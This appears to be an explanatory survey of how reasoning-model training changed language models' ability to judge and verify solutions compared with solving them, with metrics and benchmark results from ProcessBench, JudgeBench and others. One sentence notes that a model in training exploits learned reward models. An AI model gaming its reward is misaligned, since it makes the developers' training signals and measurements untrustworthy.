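# How Reasoning-Model Training Changed Judging Relative to Generating, 2024 to 2026

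## What are reasoning models, and how is judging compared with generating?

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out a long stretch of working before answering. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025. Both solved competition mathematics and programming problems far better than earlier chat models. People also use language models to judge work, such as by marking a solution right or wrong, choosing the better of two answers, or finding the step where a proof fails. Developers use these judgments to filter a model's answers, grade other models, and supply training rewards where no answer key exists. The training behind o1 and R1 aimed to improve problem solving. Whether it improved judging equally is a separate empirical question, and comparing the wrong numbers can easily lead to an incorrect conclusion.

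### From chain of thought to reinforcement learning

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "chain of thought" in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* to mean a series of intermediate reasoning steps. They put a few worked examples into the prompt, and the model imitated them by writing out its own steps. With eight such examples and no change to the model itself, Google's PaLM 540B reached the best score at the time on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems.

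In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded outputs more likely. Developers of chat models had usually taken the reward from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), which sets out an open training recipe, replaced that network with a simple checking function and introduced the name reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). For a word problem, the function extracts the final number and compares it with the answer key. A match earns 10 points and anything else earns 0. The early gains were modest, with the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model going from 84.3% to 87.6% on the math benchmark GSM8K. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) still uses this kind of rule, giving a reward of 1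 for a matching answer and 0 otherwise.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) described training o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning on its chain of thought, but did not give the recipe. OpenAI reported that accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent thinking about each problem. On the 2024 AIME, a 15-question American school math competition, GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74%. Taking a majority vote over 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to rank 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. The 93% score therefore depended partly on judging. OpenAI hid the raw reasoning traces (the long working text) and showed users a summary.

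DeepSeek published both its method and its models. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a base model by reinforcement learning alone and called the result R1-Zero. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program rewarded each answer for being correct and for putting the working inside designated tags. It checked correctness by matching the known result in mathematics or running test cases on code. The algorithm then scored each answer by subtracting the mean reward of the 16 from the answer's own reward and dividing by their standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and all 16 have the correct format, each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training pushes the model towards whatever the four right answers have in common. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, and the format is again correct throughout, their rewards are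 equal and training has no basis for favouring any of them.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, although training did not reward length. Its reasoning traces began to include reflection, alternative approaches and checks on earlier steps, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent. R1 went through further training stages, partly to make its traces readable, and scored 79.8% on the same test.

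The program marks R1-Zero's own final answer. The model never had to mark anybody else's solution and earned nothing for recognising a wrong one, so any skill at judging had to arise as a by-product of learning to solve problems. The self-checking in the traces gives some reason to expect such a by-product, but writing "wait" is not yet evidence that the model can tell when its reasoning has gone wrong. Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because a model in training finds ways to exploit them, so the method also needs tasks that a program can check.

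### Why checking looks easier than doing

Judging is easier than generating for some tasks, as intuition strongly suggests, but not for all. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the example of Sudoku, where filling in a grid takes many trials but checking a completed one is trivial. He also notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

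The advantage also depends on what information the checker has. Wei points out that anyone with an answer key can check a competition problem at once, and anyone with good tests can check a program without reading it. RLVR relies on this kind of checking. A model acting as judge usually has only the problem and an attempted solution, so it may have to redo much of the solving. People face the same difficulty. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) hired experts with doctoral-level mathematics to find the first error in worked solutions. The experts hesitated whenever they were unsure of the correct approach, and the team eventually gave them reference solutions.

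Before reasoning models, the evidence on self-checking was discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had a model answer a question, review its answer for problems, and then answer again using that review. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell only from 75.9% to 74.7% on GSM8K, but it fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on a test of common-sense questions after a single round. When the researchers used the true answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right, accuracy rose, reaching 97.5% for GPT-4 on GSM8K. That version can never turn a right answer into a wrong one, so the improvement is little evidence that the model can judge its own answers.

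Huang and colleagues traced the decline to the judging step. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, and when it changed an answer, it more often made a right one wrong than a wrong one right. The size of the effect should be read with caution. They tested GPT-4 on 200 sampled questions, so the first drop amounts to eight questions, and a model that starts at 95.5% has many more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. The size also depended on the wording of the review prompt. GPT-4-Turbo lost three and a half points with the default prompt but only half a point with a different one. The direction was consistent, though, and two years later *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) still found little gain when strong reasoning models checked their own answers.

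### How to score a verifier

Self-correction combines two abilities, noticing a mistake and repairing it. To measure judging by itself, researchers separate the roles. A generator produces solutions, and a verifier receives a problem with a solution and accepts or rejects the solution. The verifier may be a critic model, which is a general language model prompted to look for errors, or a process reward model (PRM), which is trained to score each step. A verifier that compares or scores whole answers is usually called a judge.

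Two rates describe a verifier that accepts or rejects:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct work that it accepts.
- The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of incorrect work that it rejects.

Either rate alone is worthless, since a verifier can reach a perfect TPR by accepting everything. There are two common ways to combine them. Balanced accuracy is the plain average, (TPR + TNR) / 2. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean, 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR), which stays close to the lower of the two rates. A verifier that accepts everything has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0. Its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as for coin-tossing, and its balanced F1 is 0. (Zheng and colleagues call this harmonic mean simply "F1". The usual F1 in statistics combines the TPR with precision, the share of accepted items that are correct, and gives different numbers.)

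The difference matters in practice because weak verifiers accept nearly everything. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians mark 1,860 steps in model-written solutions to olympiad problems, then had other models mark the same steps. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored a mediocre 56% on balanced accuracy but only 25% on balanced F1. Together, these scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 14% of the incorrect ones.

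Lu and colleagues define verifier gain to measure how much a verifier helps a particular generator, which neither of the previous measures shows. It is the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the share of all the generator's answers that are correct. For example, if a generator is right 60% of the time and the verifier has a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7, then out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 54 of the 60 correct ones and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. So 54 of the 66 accepted answers, or 82%, are correct, and the gain is about 22 points.

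Now take a generator that is right 90% of the time and a verifier with a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.3. The verifier accepts 85.5 of the 90 correct answers and 7 of the 10 wrong ones. About 92.4% of what it accepts is correct, and the gain is only about 2 points. Two things changed between these cases, the generator and the verifier, and swapping the pairs shows what each contributes:

| Generator accuracy | Verifier (TPR / TNR) | Answers accepted | Correct among accepted | Verifier gain | Verdicts that are right |
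|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.90 / 0.70 | 66% | 82% | 22 points | 82% |
| 60% | 0.95 / 0.30 | 85% | 67% | 7 points | 69% |
| 90% | 0.90 / 0.70 | 84% | 96% | 6 points | 88% |
| 90% | 0.95 / 0.30 | 92.5% | 92.4% | 2 points | 88.5% |
| 90% | 1 / 0 (accepts all) | 100% | 90% | 0 points | 90% |

The better verifier's gain falls from 22 points to 6 only because the generator improved. The last column shows that plain accuracy can be misleading. With the stronger generator, the verifier that checks nothing has the highest share of correct verdicts but adds no value.

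If a is the generator's accuracy, the gain equals a × (1 − a) × (TPR + TNR − 1), divided by the share of answers accepted. The gain is positive only when TPR and TNR add up to more than 1, and it shrinks towards zero as a approaches 1 because there are few wrong answers left to filter out.

Verifier gain assumes an ideal case in which the generator keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer, with no limit on attempts. Lu and colleagues compared the gain this predicts with real resampling for 144 pairs of models, allowing up to ten attempts per problem, and the prediction became more accurate as the number of attempts grew. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calculates a similar gain for each problem and then averages the results. This matters because a verifier that accepts every answer to easy problems and rejects every answer to hard ones can look useful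 when all the answers are pooled, even though it hasn't separated right answers from wrong ones on any single problem.

The phrase "generation-verification gap" also needs a definition each time it appears. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the improvement a generator gets when a verifier filters or reweights its answers. For accept-or-reject verdicts, this is much the same as verifier gain. Because a generator with 99% accuracy can improve by at most one point, the paper also reports a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible. On that scale, the 22-point gain above is 55% of the available 40 points, and the 2-point gain is 24% of the available 10. The second pair still does worse, but by much less than in raw points.

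### Why a solve rate and a judging score do not subtract

Subtracting a model's score as a solver from its score as a judge is a misleading way to measure the advantage of judging, partly because guessing produces different scores on the two tasks. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) gave models pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and also had some of the models solve the same questions. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and picked the right answer in 56.6% of the pairs. The scores are close, but guessing gets a solver almost nothing on a coding problem, whereas Tan and colleagues put guessing between two answers at 50%. Measured from that 50% baseline, GPT-4o covered only 13% of the distance to a perfect score as a judge.

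Even that correction is uncertain, because it depends on the choice of baseline. Tan and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as errors, so a judge that guessed at random each time would score 25%. Measured from 25%, GPT-4o had covered 42% of the distance to a perfect score, about three times the figure from the earlier baseline.

Another problem is class balance, the mix of correct and incorrect work in a test, which can change a verifier's score even when its ability stays the same. In the test set of Zheng and colleagues, 193 of the 400 solutions to GSM8K problems are free of errors, against 241 of the 1,000 solutions to the hardest olympiad problems. A verifier that accepted everything would be right on 48% of the first group and 24% of the second. Class balance also matters, less obviously, in a comparison by Pandit and colleagues, who had three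 models check their own solutions. The share of steps each model marked in agreement with human experts was consistently higher than the share it had got right, and they concluded that verifying tends to be easier than solving. But a model that approved all its own steps would agree with the experts on exactly the steps that were right, so the two shares would be equal. The result therefore shows only that the models correctly rejected more steps than they wrongly rejected.

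The problem sets also differ. Tan and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, because those yield both a correct and an incorrect answer. This excluded questions it always or never solved, so a judging score on the remaining questions cannot be compared directly with a solve rate on an ordinary exam.

### Three questions to keep apart

Whether judging improved is the simplest question to test. Older and newer models judge the same fixed collection of work with known errors. The results must include both the true positive rate (TPR) and the true negative rate (TNR), since a rise in one can hide a fall in the other.

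It is harder to tell whether judging improved as much as generating, because the comparison needs a common scale and some control over what the judge sees. Song and colleagues found that the improvement from filtering grows with a stronger verifier and shrinks with a stronger generator. When a new model judges its own answers, both the verifier and the generator have changed. The new model can be a better judge than its predecessor on any fixed set of solutions and still gain less from filtering its own answers, because it makes fewer mistakes and, as Song and colleagues expect of very accurate generators, subtler ones.

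Another question is whether longer thinking helps a model judge as much as it helps it solve problems. Testing this means keeping the model the same and changing only its reasoning effort, a setting such as low, medium or high that controls how long it works before answering. If the judging score rises with effort, thinking helps the model judge. Comparing that gain with the gain in solving requires the same model's solve rates on the same problems at the same settings. The comparison also has to account for how far each score started from chance and from its ceiling.

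## Did reasoning models get better at finding and explaining mistakes in worked solutions?

Reasoning models got much better at finding mistakes in short mathematical solutions. The main evidence comes from ProcessBench, a test that Zheng and colleagues released in December 2024, in which every model judges the same fixed set of solutions. It is less clear whether reasoning models also got better at explaining mistakes in a way that helps someone repair the solution.

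### How ProcessBench works

The test contains 3,400 solutions to problems from four older collections: 400 for GSM8K (grade-school problems) and 1,000 each for MATH (competition problems), OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both olympiad-level). Twelve chat models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Some of these models split their text into tiny fragments and others into long blocks, so another model re-divided every solution into logically complete steps.

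A verifier reads the problem and the numbered steps, then returns the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if it finds no error. Wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts and missing justifications all count as errors. Zheng and colleagues ask only for the earliest error because the steps after it are hard to label as correct or incorrect. For example, if a step finds x = 2 when x should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but still give a wrong result.

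Three experts labelled each solution with the help of reference solutions. When they disagreed, up to two more experts labelled it until three gave the same label. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts agreed. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three experts all agreed on only 48%, so where an error begins is partly a matter of judgment.

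One test item asks for an integer n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. Step 0 of the solution recalls that cosine repeats every 360°, and step 1 subtracts 360 from 568 to get cos 208°. Step 2 then turns cos 208° into cos(−28°) by applying the identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is false because cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ. Step 3 rewrites the result as cos 28°. The solution is labeled 2 because step 2 is the first wrong step. The correct n is 152, since cos 208° = cos(360° − 208°).

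QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, found the error. In its critique, it accepts steps 0 and 1, then goes through several identities related to the one in step 2 without establishing whether that one holds. Then it tries θ = 30°. The cosine of 30° is √3/2 and the cosine of 150° is −√3/2, so the identity fails and the model identifies step 2 as the error. It never works out that n is 152. Checking was easier than solving here because a single counterexample was enough to disprove the identity.

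The score is a balanced F1, and it is stricter than one based on accept-or-reject verdicts because a verifier gets credit on a flawed solution only if it names the exact step that is wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that guessing by position finds that step in 19% to 23% of the flawed solutions from three of the four collections. A guesser also has to decide how often to report an error. If it has a 20% chance of naming the right step, its best policy is to report an error about 70% of the time, which gives a balanced F1 of only about 19 out of 100.

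### How much reasoning models gained

Zheng and colleagues compared prompted critic models with process reward models (PRMs). These are some of their balanced F1 scores:

| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best PRM (7 billion parameters) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, chat model | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o, chat model | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
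| QwQ-32B-Preview, reasoning model | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini, reasoning model | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

OpenAI's o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1, leads GPT-4o by more on harder problems, with a margin of 14 points on GSM8K, 36 on OlympiadBench and 29 on Omni-MATH. Much of that increase comes from the greater room for improvement on harder problems. o1-mini closed 67% of the gap between GPT-4o's score and 100 on GSM8K, 70% on MATH, 74% on OlympiadBench and 62% on Omni-MATH. Reasoning therefore removed roughly the same fraction of GPT-4o's shortfall at every level, which is still impressive on olympiad problems.

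On Omni-MATH, o1-mini located the first error in 75% of the flawed solutions, against 45% for GPT-4o. It also accepted 92% of the correct ones, against 66%, so it was not simply harsher. QwQ-32B-Preview located the first error in 56% of the flawed solutions, against 37% for Qwen2.5-72B, but it accepted only 68% of the correct ones, against 91%. Part of its apparent advantage in finding errors therefore came from a greater readiness to object.

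QwQ-32B-Preview's score also depended on voting. The open models in the table were scored on the most common of eight answers, while GPT-4o and o1-mini answered once. When the open models answered once, QwQ-32B-Preview's average fell to about 49, below Qwen2.5-72B's 58.5. On its own, this result could cast doubt on whether reasoning training had helped an open model judge at all.

Three months later, *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) reported a closer comparison. With one answer each, the chat model Qwen2.5-32B scored 45.0 on ProcessBench, and a Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning traces from R1 scored 75.5. The second model had not been trained as an evaluator. Its gain ranged from 20 points on GSM8K to 35 on Omni-MATH, and again closed a similar share of the gap to a perfect score on each collection, between 52% and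 58%. The preview of QwQ-32B had depended on voting, but the finished version scored 74.5 with a single answer.

These results do not settle whether judging improved as much as solving, because Zheng and colleagues did not measure how often each verifier could solve the same problems. The solutions also came from weaker models that do not reason at length, and o1-mini could presumably solve many of the problems itself. A verifier that can solve a problem can work out its own answer and look for where the solution departs from it. It could not do this for a problem beyond its ability.

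### Critics against process reward models

A conventional PRM scores the steps without writing out any reasoning, so it can't check a step by working through a test value such as θ = 30°. A critic model can, and Zheng and colleagues attribute the critics' better results to this extra reasoning.

Zheng and colleagues also blame the way developers labelled the training data for most PRMs. The widely used Math-Shepherd method takes a partial solution, has a model continue it many times, and rates the latest step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. The rating therefore depends on which model writes the continuations, and a bad step can get a high rating because models often reach right answers by flawed steps. Math-Shepherd averaged 31.5 on ProcessBench and scored 23.8 on the Omni-MATH portion, barely better than guessing. The best PRM in the table, which they trained on human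 step labels, averaged 56.5.

But the successful critics were much larger than the PRMs, which confounds the comparison. The best PRM was made by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on step labels, and it scored nearly 37 points higher than the same model prompted as a critic, which averaged only 19.9 even with voting. Reasoning training closed almost all of that gap without any step labels, since a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces scored 54.5 in *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators*.

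Larger and better-trained PRMs then overtook critics that read a solution once. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3, against 75.5 for the 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces. That critic scored 78.6, slightly more than the PRM, when it examined each step in a separate run, and 82.8 when it examined each step eight times and took the majority verdict. Solutions average between seven and eight steps, so the eight-run method takes about 60 runs per solution, while the PRM takes one pass. The chat model Qwen2.5-32B also gained 15 points from examining each step separately, which suggests that ordinary critics did worse partly because they checked each step too briefly.

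Newer PRMs write an analysis before scoring, so the old division between the two types has largely disappeared. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model of this kind that scored 74.3, slightly more than a 7-billion-parameter PRM from early 2025 that only outputs scores. For each step, the model receives the earlier steps, its own verdicts on them, and the later steps. Access to the later steps cut the share of cases in which it flagged the wrong step from 37.6% to 15.7%.

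Later steps can help locate a mistake because it may look reasonable until its consequences contradict something further on. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that checks whether each step follows from what came before and properly supports the next step, then searches backwards for the most likely source of the error. On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, the procedure raised Qwen2.5-32B's rate of locating errors from 46% to 68%. A procedure that only checks forwards, block by block, also reached 68%, so checking backwards added nothing for this model on short solutions. Checking backwards mattered more on long chains of artificial sums. With Llama-3.3-70B, the two methods were almost level on the shortest chains, but on the longest, checking backwards raised the score from 47% to 57%.

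A first-error label also can't represent a solution that goes wrong and then recovers, as a reasoning model's working often does. To address this, Gan, Zhou and colleagues' *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses a PRM that estimates the probability that each step breaks a valid argument and the probability that it repairs a broken one. If the argument so far has a 90% chance of being valid, and the next step has a 10% chance of breaking a valid argument and a 50% chance of repairing a broken one, the chance that the argument is valid after that step is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 86%.

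### Is ProcessBench saturated?

ProcessBench no longer separates strong models well, although no verifier in these comparisons has come close to 100. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured 84.6 for GPT-5, 84.4 for their own 20-billion-parameter evaluator, 83.5 for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B and 82.1 for the much smaller GPT-5-nano. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano was 2.5 points, compared with 25 points when they tested the two models on JudgeBench's pairs of answers.

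All of these scores are below the 87.9 that o1-mini had reached ten months earlier, but the two teams used different prompts, so the gap doesn't establish that judging got worse. GPT-5 is close to o1-mini on GSM8K (91.4 against 93.2) and falls behind mainly on the olympiad problems, where the experts had the most trouble agreeing. On Omni-MATH it scored 76.9, and GPT-5-nano scored 77.1. Many of a strong verifier's remaining "mistakes" may be disputes about which step first went wrong or how much justification a step needs. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some labels may be inaccurate, particularly on the hardest problems. If so, the highest score a verifier can realistically reach is well below 100, though nobody has measured it.

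Developers of PRMs still use the test. In a comparison that Zhang and colleagues published in November 2026, o1-mini scored highest, at 87.9. The comparison includes no frontier model from 2026, so it provides little evidence of how today's best models would do.

Other researchers have applied the first-error format outside mathematics. *LSR-Ben* (2026) uses it for logic and science, where logical errors make up 65% of the labelled mistakes and computational errors only 9%. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) uses it for models that use tools, and tests 20 of them, including GPT-5.2. A judge can less often check an agent's action or a logical deduction by recomputing a number and comparing, so these benchmarks should be a better test of whether the ability to find mistakes extends beyond mathematics.

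### Does the critique help to fix the solution?

Explaining what is wrong with a faulty step is more useful than only pointing to it. For a long time, critique benchmarks mostly ignored the explanation and checked only the verdict, even though a model can correctly call a solution wrong while objecting to a step that is fine. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people read critiques from one such benchmark. They found that 81% reached the right verdict, but about a third of those were poor critiques.

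Tang and colleagues therefore score a critique by its result. The model receives a problem and a solution, writes a critique, and then writes a corrected solution. The score is the share of corrected solutions with the right final answer. The test has 2,093 solutions from eight collections, five in mathematics and three of multiple-choice questions, mostly in science. Half the solutions are right to begin with, so a model that returned every one unchanged would score about 50%. The table shows averages over the eight collections, in percent:

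| Model | Correct when solving alone | Correct after critiquing another model's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 67.6 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0 | 57.2 |
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 65.6 |
| Mistral Large | 58.9 | 61.0 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 55.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.0 | 55.8 |

The only reasoning model, o1-mini, is the best critic but ranks third as a solver. Tang and colleagues conclude that the chat models match it at solving problems but lag well behind at critique. The claim about solving is doubtful, because o1-mini's solving score of 59.3 probably understates its ability. Working alone, it got 20% on a set of college mathematics problems where every other model got at least 40%, and 68% on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions where the others got at least 87%. When it reviewed its own answers, those scores rose to 44% and 88%, which looks more like a problem with answer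 format than a lack of knowledge.

On the individual collections, o1-mini did better than GPT-4o at critique, but its lead was not consistently larger or smaller than its lead in solving. On OlympiadBench, it led by 13 points when solving and by 12 after critique. On MATH, the leads were 5 and 17. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they were 22 and 14, and both models scored below 50% after critique, so they changed more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right.

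The measure also mixes the two abilities, because the same model writes the critique and the correction. A strong solver can write a superficial critique and then solve the problem afresh. Tang and colleagues adjusted the prompt and added a check to discourage this. *EnGRICH* (2026) separates the roles by giving the critiques to fixed models, Qwen3-32B and a 14-billion-parameter Ministral, which then edit the answers. The critic can't make up for a poor critique by correcting the answer itself, although the result still depends partly on which candidate answer is passed on for editing. *RefCritic* (2025) makes successful revision part of the training reward, and reports that the resulting critic could also locate errors on ProcessBench without having trained on step labels.

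Writing out a critique seems to add some benefit of its own. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), a separate critique stage before revision improved results in most settings and helped weaker models most.

In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether revision fails because models miss the faults or because they can't fix them. They gave 34 models 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including mathematics, law and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no requirements. GPT-4.1 checks the answer against the list, and the answer passes only if it meets every requirement. The models had five turns, one to answer and up to four to revise.

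The models barely improved when they had to find the faults themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 29.5% to 31.3%, GPT-5 went from 27.5% to 29.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 8.1% to 7.9%. When the researchers told the models which requirements they had failed, DeepSeek-R1 rose to 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.1 went from 18.7% to 98.4%. When the researchers supplied the whole checklist without marking the failures, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8%. Lee and colleagues conclude that models can repair faults but struggle to identify them.

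That conclusion fits the numbers, but the jump from 31% to 76% exaggerates how bad models are at finding their own errors. The checklists come from graders' criteria or reference answers, so some of the jump must come from new information about what a good answer should contain. A law student who omits a point the examiner wanted has not necessarily overlooked an error in the essay, and a requirement on a mathematics problem may reveal part of the solution.

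Reasoning training made a small difference in the unaided setting. The ordinary version of Qwen3-30B lost 1.6 points over the five turns, while its thinking version gained 1.4. DeepSeek-R1 may have done badly because its reasoning shrank by 70% after the first turn and lost most of the checking and self-correction that had filled its first attempt.

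## Did they get better at telling a right answer from a wrong one?

Reasoning models got much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, at least on questions with a definite answer. The oldest evidence comes from JudgeBench, where a judge sees two complete answers to the same question and has to pick the correct one. In its first tests, GPT-4o scored 57% and o1-preview scored 75%. By November 2026, the best reasoning models scored about 94%, under a slightly easier scoring rule. Much of that rise probably comes from judges solving the problem themselves and checking which answer matches theirs.

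### How JudgeBench works

To get pairs in which the wrong answer is hard to spot, Tan and colleagues used only questions that GPT-4o answered inconsistently. They expected a model that can't answer a question reliably to have trouble telling its good answers from its bad ones. Of the 350 pairs, 154 are on knowledge (college-level exam questions), 98 on reasoning (such as logic puzzles), 56 on competition mathematics and 42 on coding contests.

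GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, so style gives a judge little help in telling which is right. The right answers average 562 tokens (word fragments) and the wrong ones 561. A judge could also have gained points by spotting formatting errors, because Tan and colleagues' automatic checker had marked some correct answers wrong for their formatting. To remove this clue, they had a second model mark the answers again and dropped those where it disagreed with the checker.

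The judge sees each pair of answers in both orders and gets credit if both verdicts favour the right answer, or if one does and the other is a tie. A judge that tosses a coin for each order would score 25%, while one that picks an answer at random and keeps it for both orders would score 50%. A judge that always prefers the first answer would score 0%. Mistral-7B, a small chat model, came close to that when asked for only a verdict, picking the first answer in 624 of 700 judgements and scoring 7%.

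For the same reason, a judge that scores near 50% can still have some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A version of Llama-3.1-70B trained as a judge scored 57%, but its two verdicts disagreed on 18% of the pairs. When they agreed, they were right 70% of the time.

### The first reasoning models as judges

To compare models, Tan and colleagues gave each one the same prompt, which tells the judge to answer the question itself before comparing the two answers. These are some of the scores, in percent:

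| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, chat model | 50.6 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chat model | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| o1-mini, reasoning model | 58.4 | 62.2 | 82.1 | 78.6 | 65.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning model | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| o1-preview, reasoning model | 66.2 | 79.6 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 75.4 |
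| Gain, GPT-4o to o1-preview | +15.6 | +25.5 | +10.7 | +26.2 | +18.9 |

The gain in mathematics is the smallest partly because GPT-4o already scored 75% there. In coding, o1-preview closed 65% of the gap between GPT-4o's score and 100%, compared with 56% in reasoning, 43% in mathematics and only 32% in knowledge. A model can use a long chain of thought to trace a program or work through a logic puzzle, but not to recall a fact it never learned. Both R1 and o1-mini did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the knowledge questions, which is why o1-mini leads Claude by barely a point overall. The gains in coding and mathematics also rest on only 11 and 6 pairs, respectively.

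GPT-4o is an awkward baseline because it was judging its own answers. Tan and colleagues measured this effect with another 270 pairs built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude had beaten GPT-4o by 8 points on GPT-4o's pairs, but on its own pairs it scored 44.8% and lost to GPT-4o by 9. If judging its own answers lowers each model's score by the same amount, that amount is about 8 points. Adding it back to GPT-4o's score would cut o1-preview's lead from 19 points to roughly 10. This estimate is rough because the two sets have different mixes of questions, but it is close to o1-preview's 11-point lead over Claude, which was not judging its own answers on the original pairs.

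### Judging against solving, before reasoning models

Tan and colleagues also had four models solve the JudgeBench questions directly. Each cell gives the solving score first and the judging score second, in percent:

| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.7 / 50.6 | 53.1 / 54.1 | 58.9 / 75.0 | 73.8 / 59.5 | 54.6 / 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.0 / 62.3 | 62.2 / 66.3 | 60.7 / 66.1 | 88.1 / 64.3 | 64.6 / 64.3 |
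| Llama-3.1-405B | 48.1 / 55.8 | 63.3 / 54.1 | 67.9 / 69.6 | 66.7 / 50.0 | 57.7 / 56.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 / 49.4 | 42.9 / 42.9 | 37.5 / 64.3 | 64.3 / 26.2 | 40.3 / 47.1 |

(The original table has Llama's solving scores for reasoning and mathematics in each other's columns. It gives 67.86% for reasoning, which is 38 out of 56 but cannot be a share of 98 questions.)

The overall scores on the two tasks are close, and the four models rank in the same order on both. Tan and colleagues conclude that the ability to judge a pair is highly correlated with the ability to solve the problem, though four models are weak evidence for a correlation. The results differ a lot by category. All four models judged mathematics better than they solved it, although Llama did so by only one question. All four wrote working programs more often than they picked the working program from a pair, and Gemini's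 judging score for code was about chance.

A likely reason is that mathematics problems usually have a single final answer, so a judge that has solved the problem can pick the answer that matches its own. If GPT-4o did this whenever it solved the problem, and otherwise picked an answer at random and stuck to it, its solving score of 58.9% would give it a judging score of 79% in mathematics. Its actual score of 75% therefore doesn't prove a separate skill at spotting errors. Matching doesn't work for code, because two correct programs may share almost no lines. The judge has to come up with inputs itself and trace what each program does on them.

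All four models predate reasoning training, so these results are a baseline. Tan and colleagues didn't report solving scores for o1-preview or R1 on the same questions. But OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model released in early 2025, judged all 42 coding pairs correctly at its highest effort setting, so its judging score on coding can't have been lower than its solving score, whatever that was.

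### Scores in 2026

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested newer models on the same 350 pairs. They also used RewardBench, which mostly tests ordinary preferences between chat answers, safety and simpler reasoning, and HaluEval, where the judge decides whether supplied evidence supports an answer. They scored each pair in one order, so guessing gives 50%. The reasoning models ran at low effort and returned only a verdict and probabilities. Scores are in percent:

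| Judge | JudgeBench | RewardBench | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, chat model | 71.7 | 90.9 | 86.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.4 | 94.3 | 87.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9 | 91.1 | 87.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9 | 92.2 | 89.5 |
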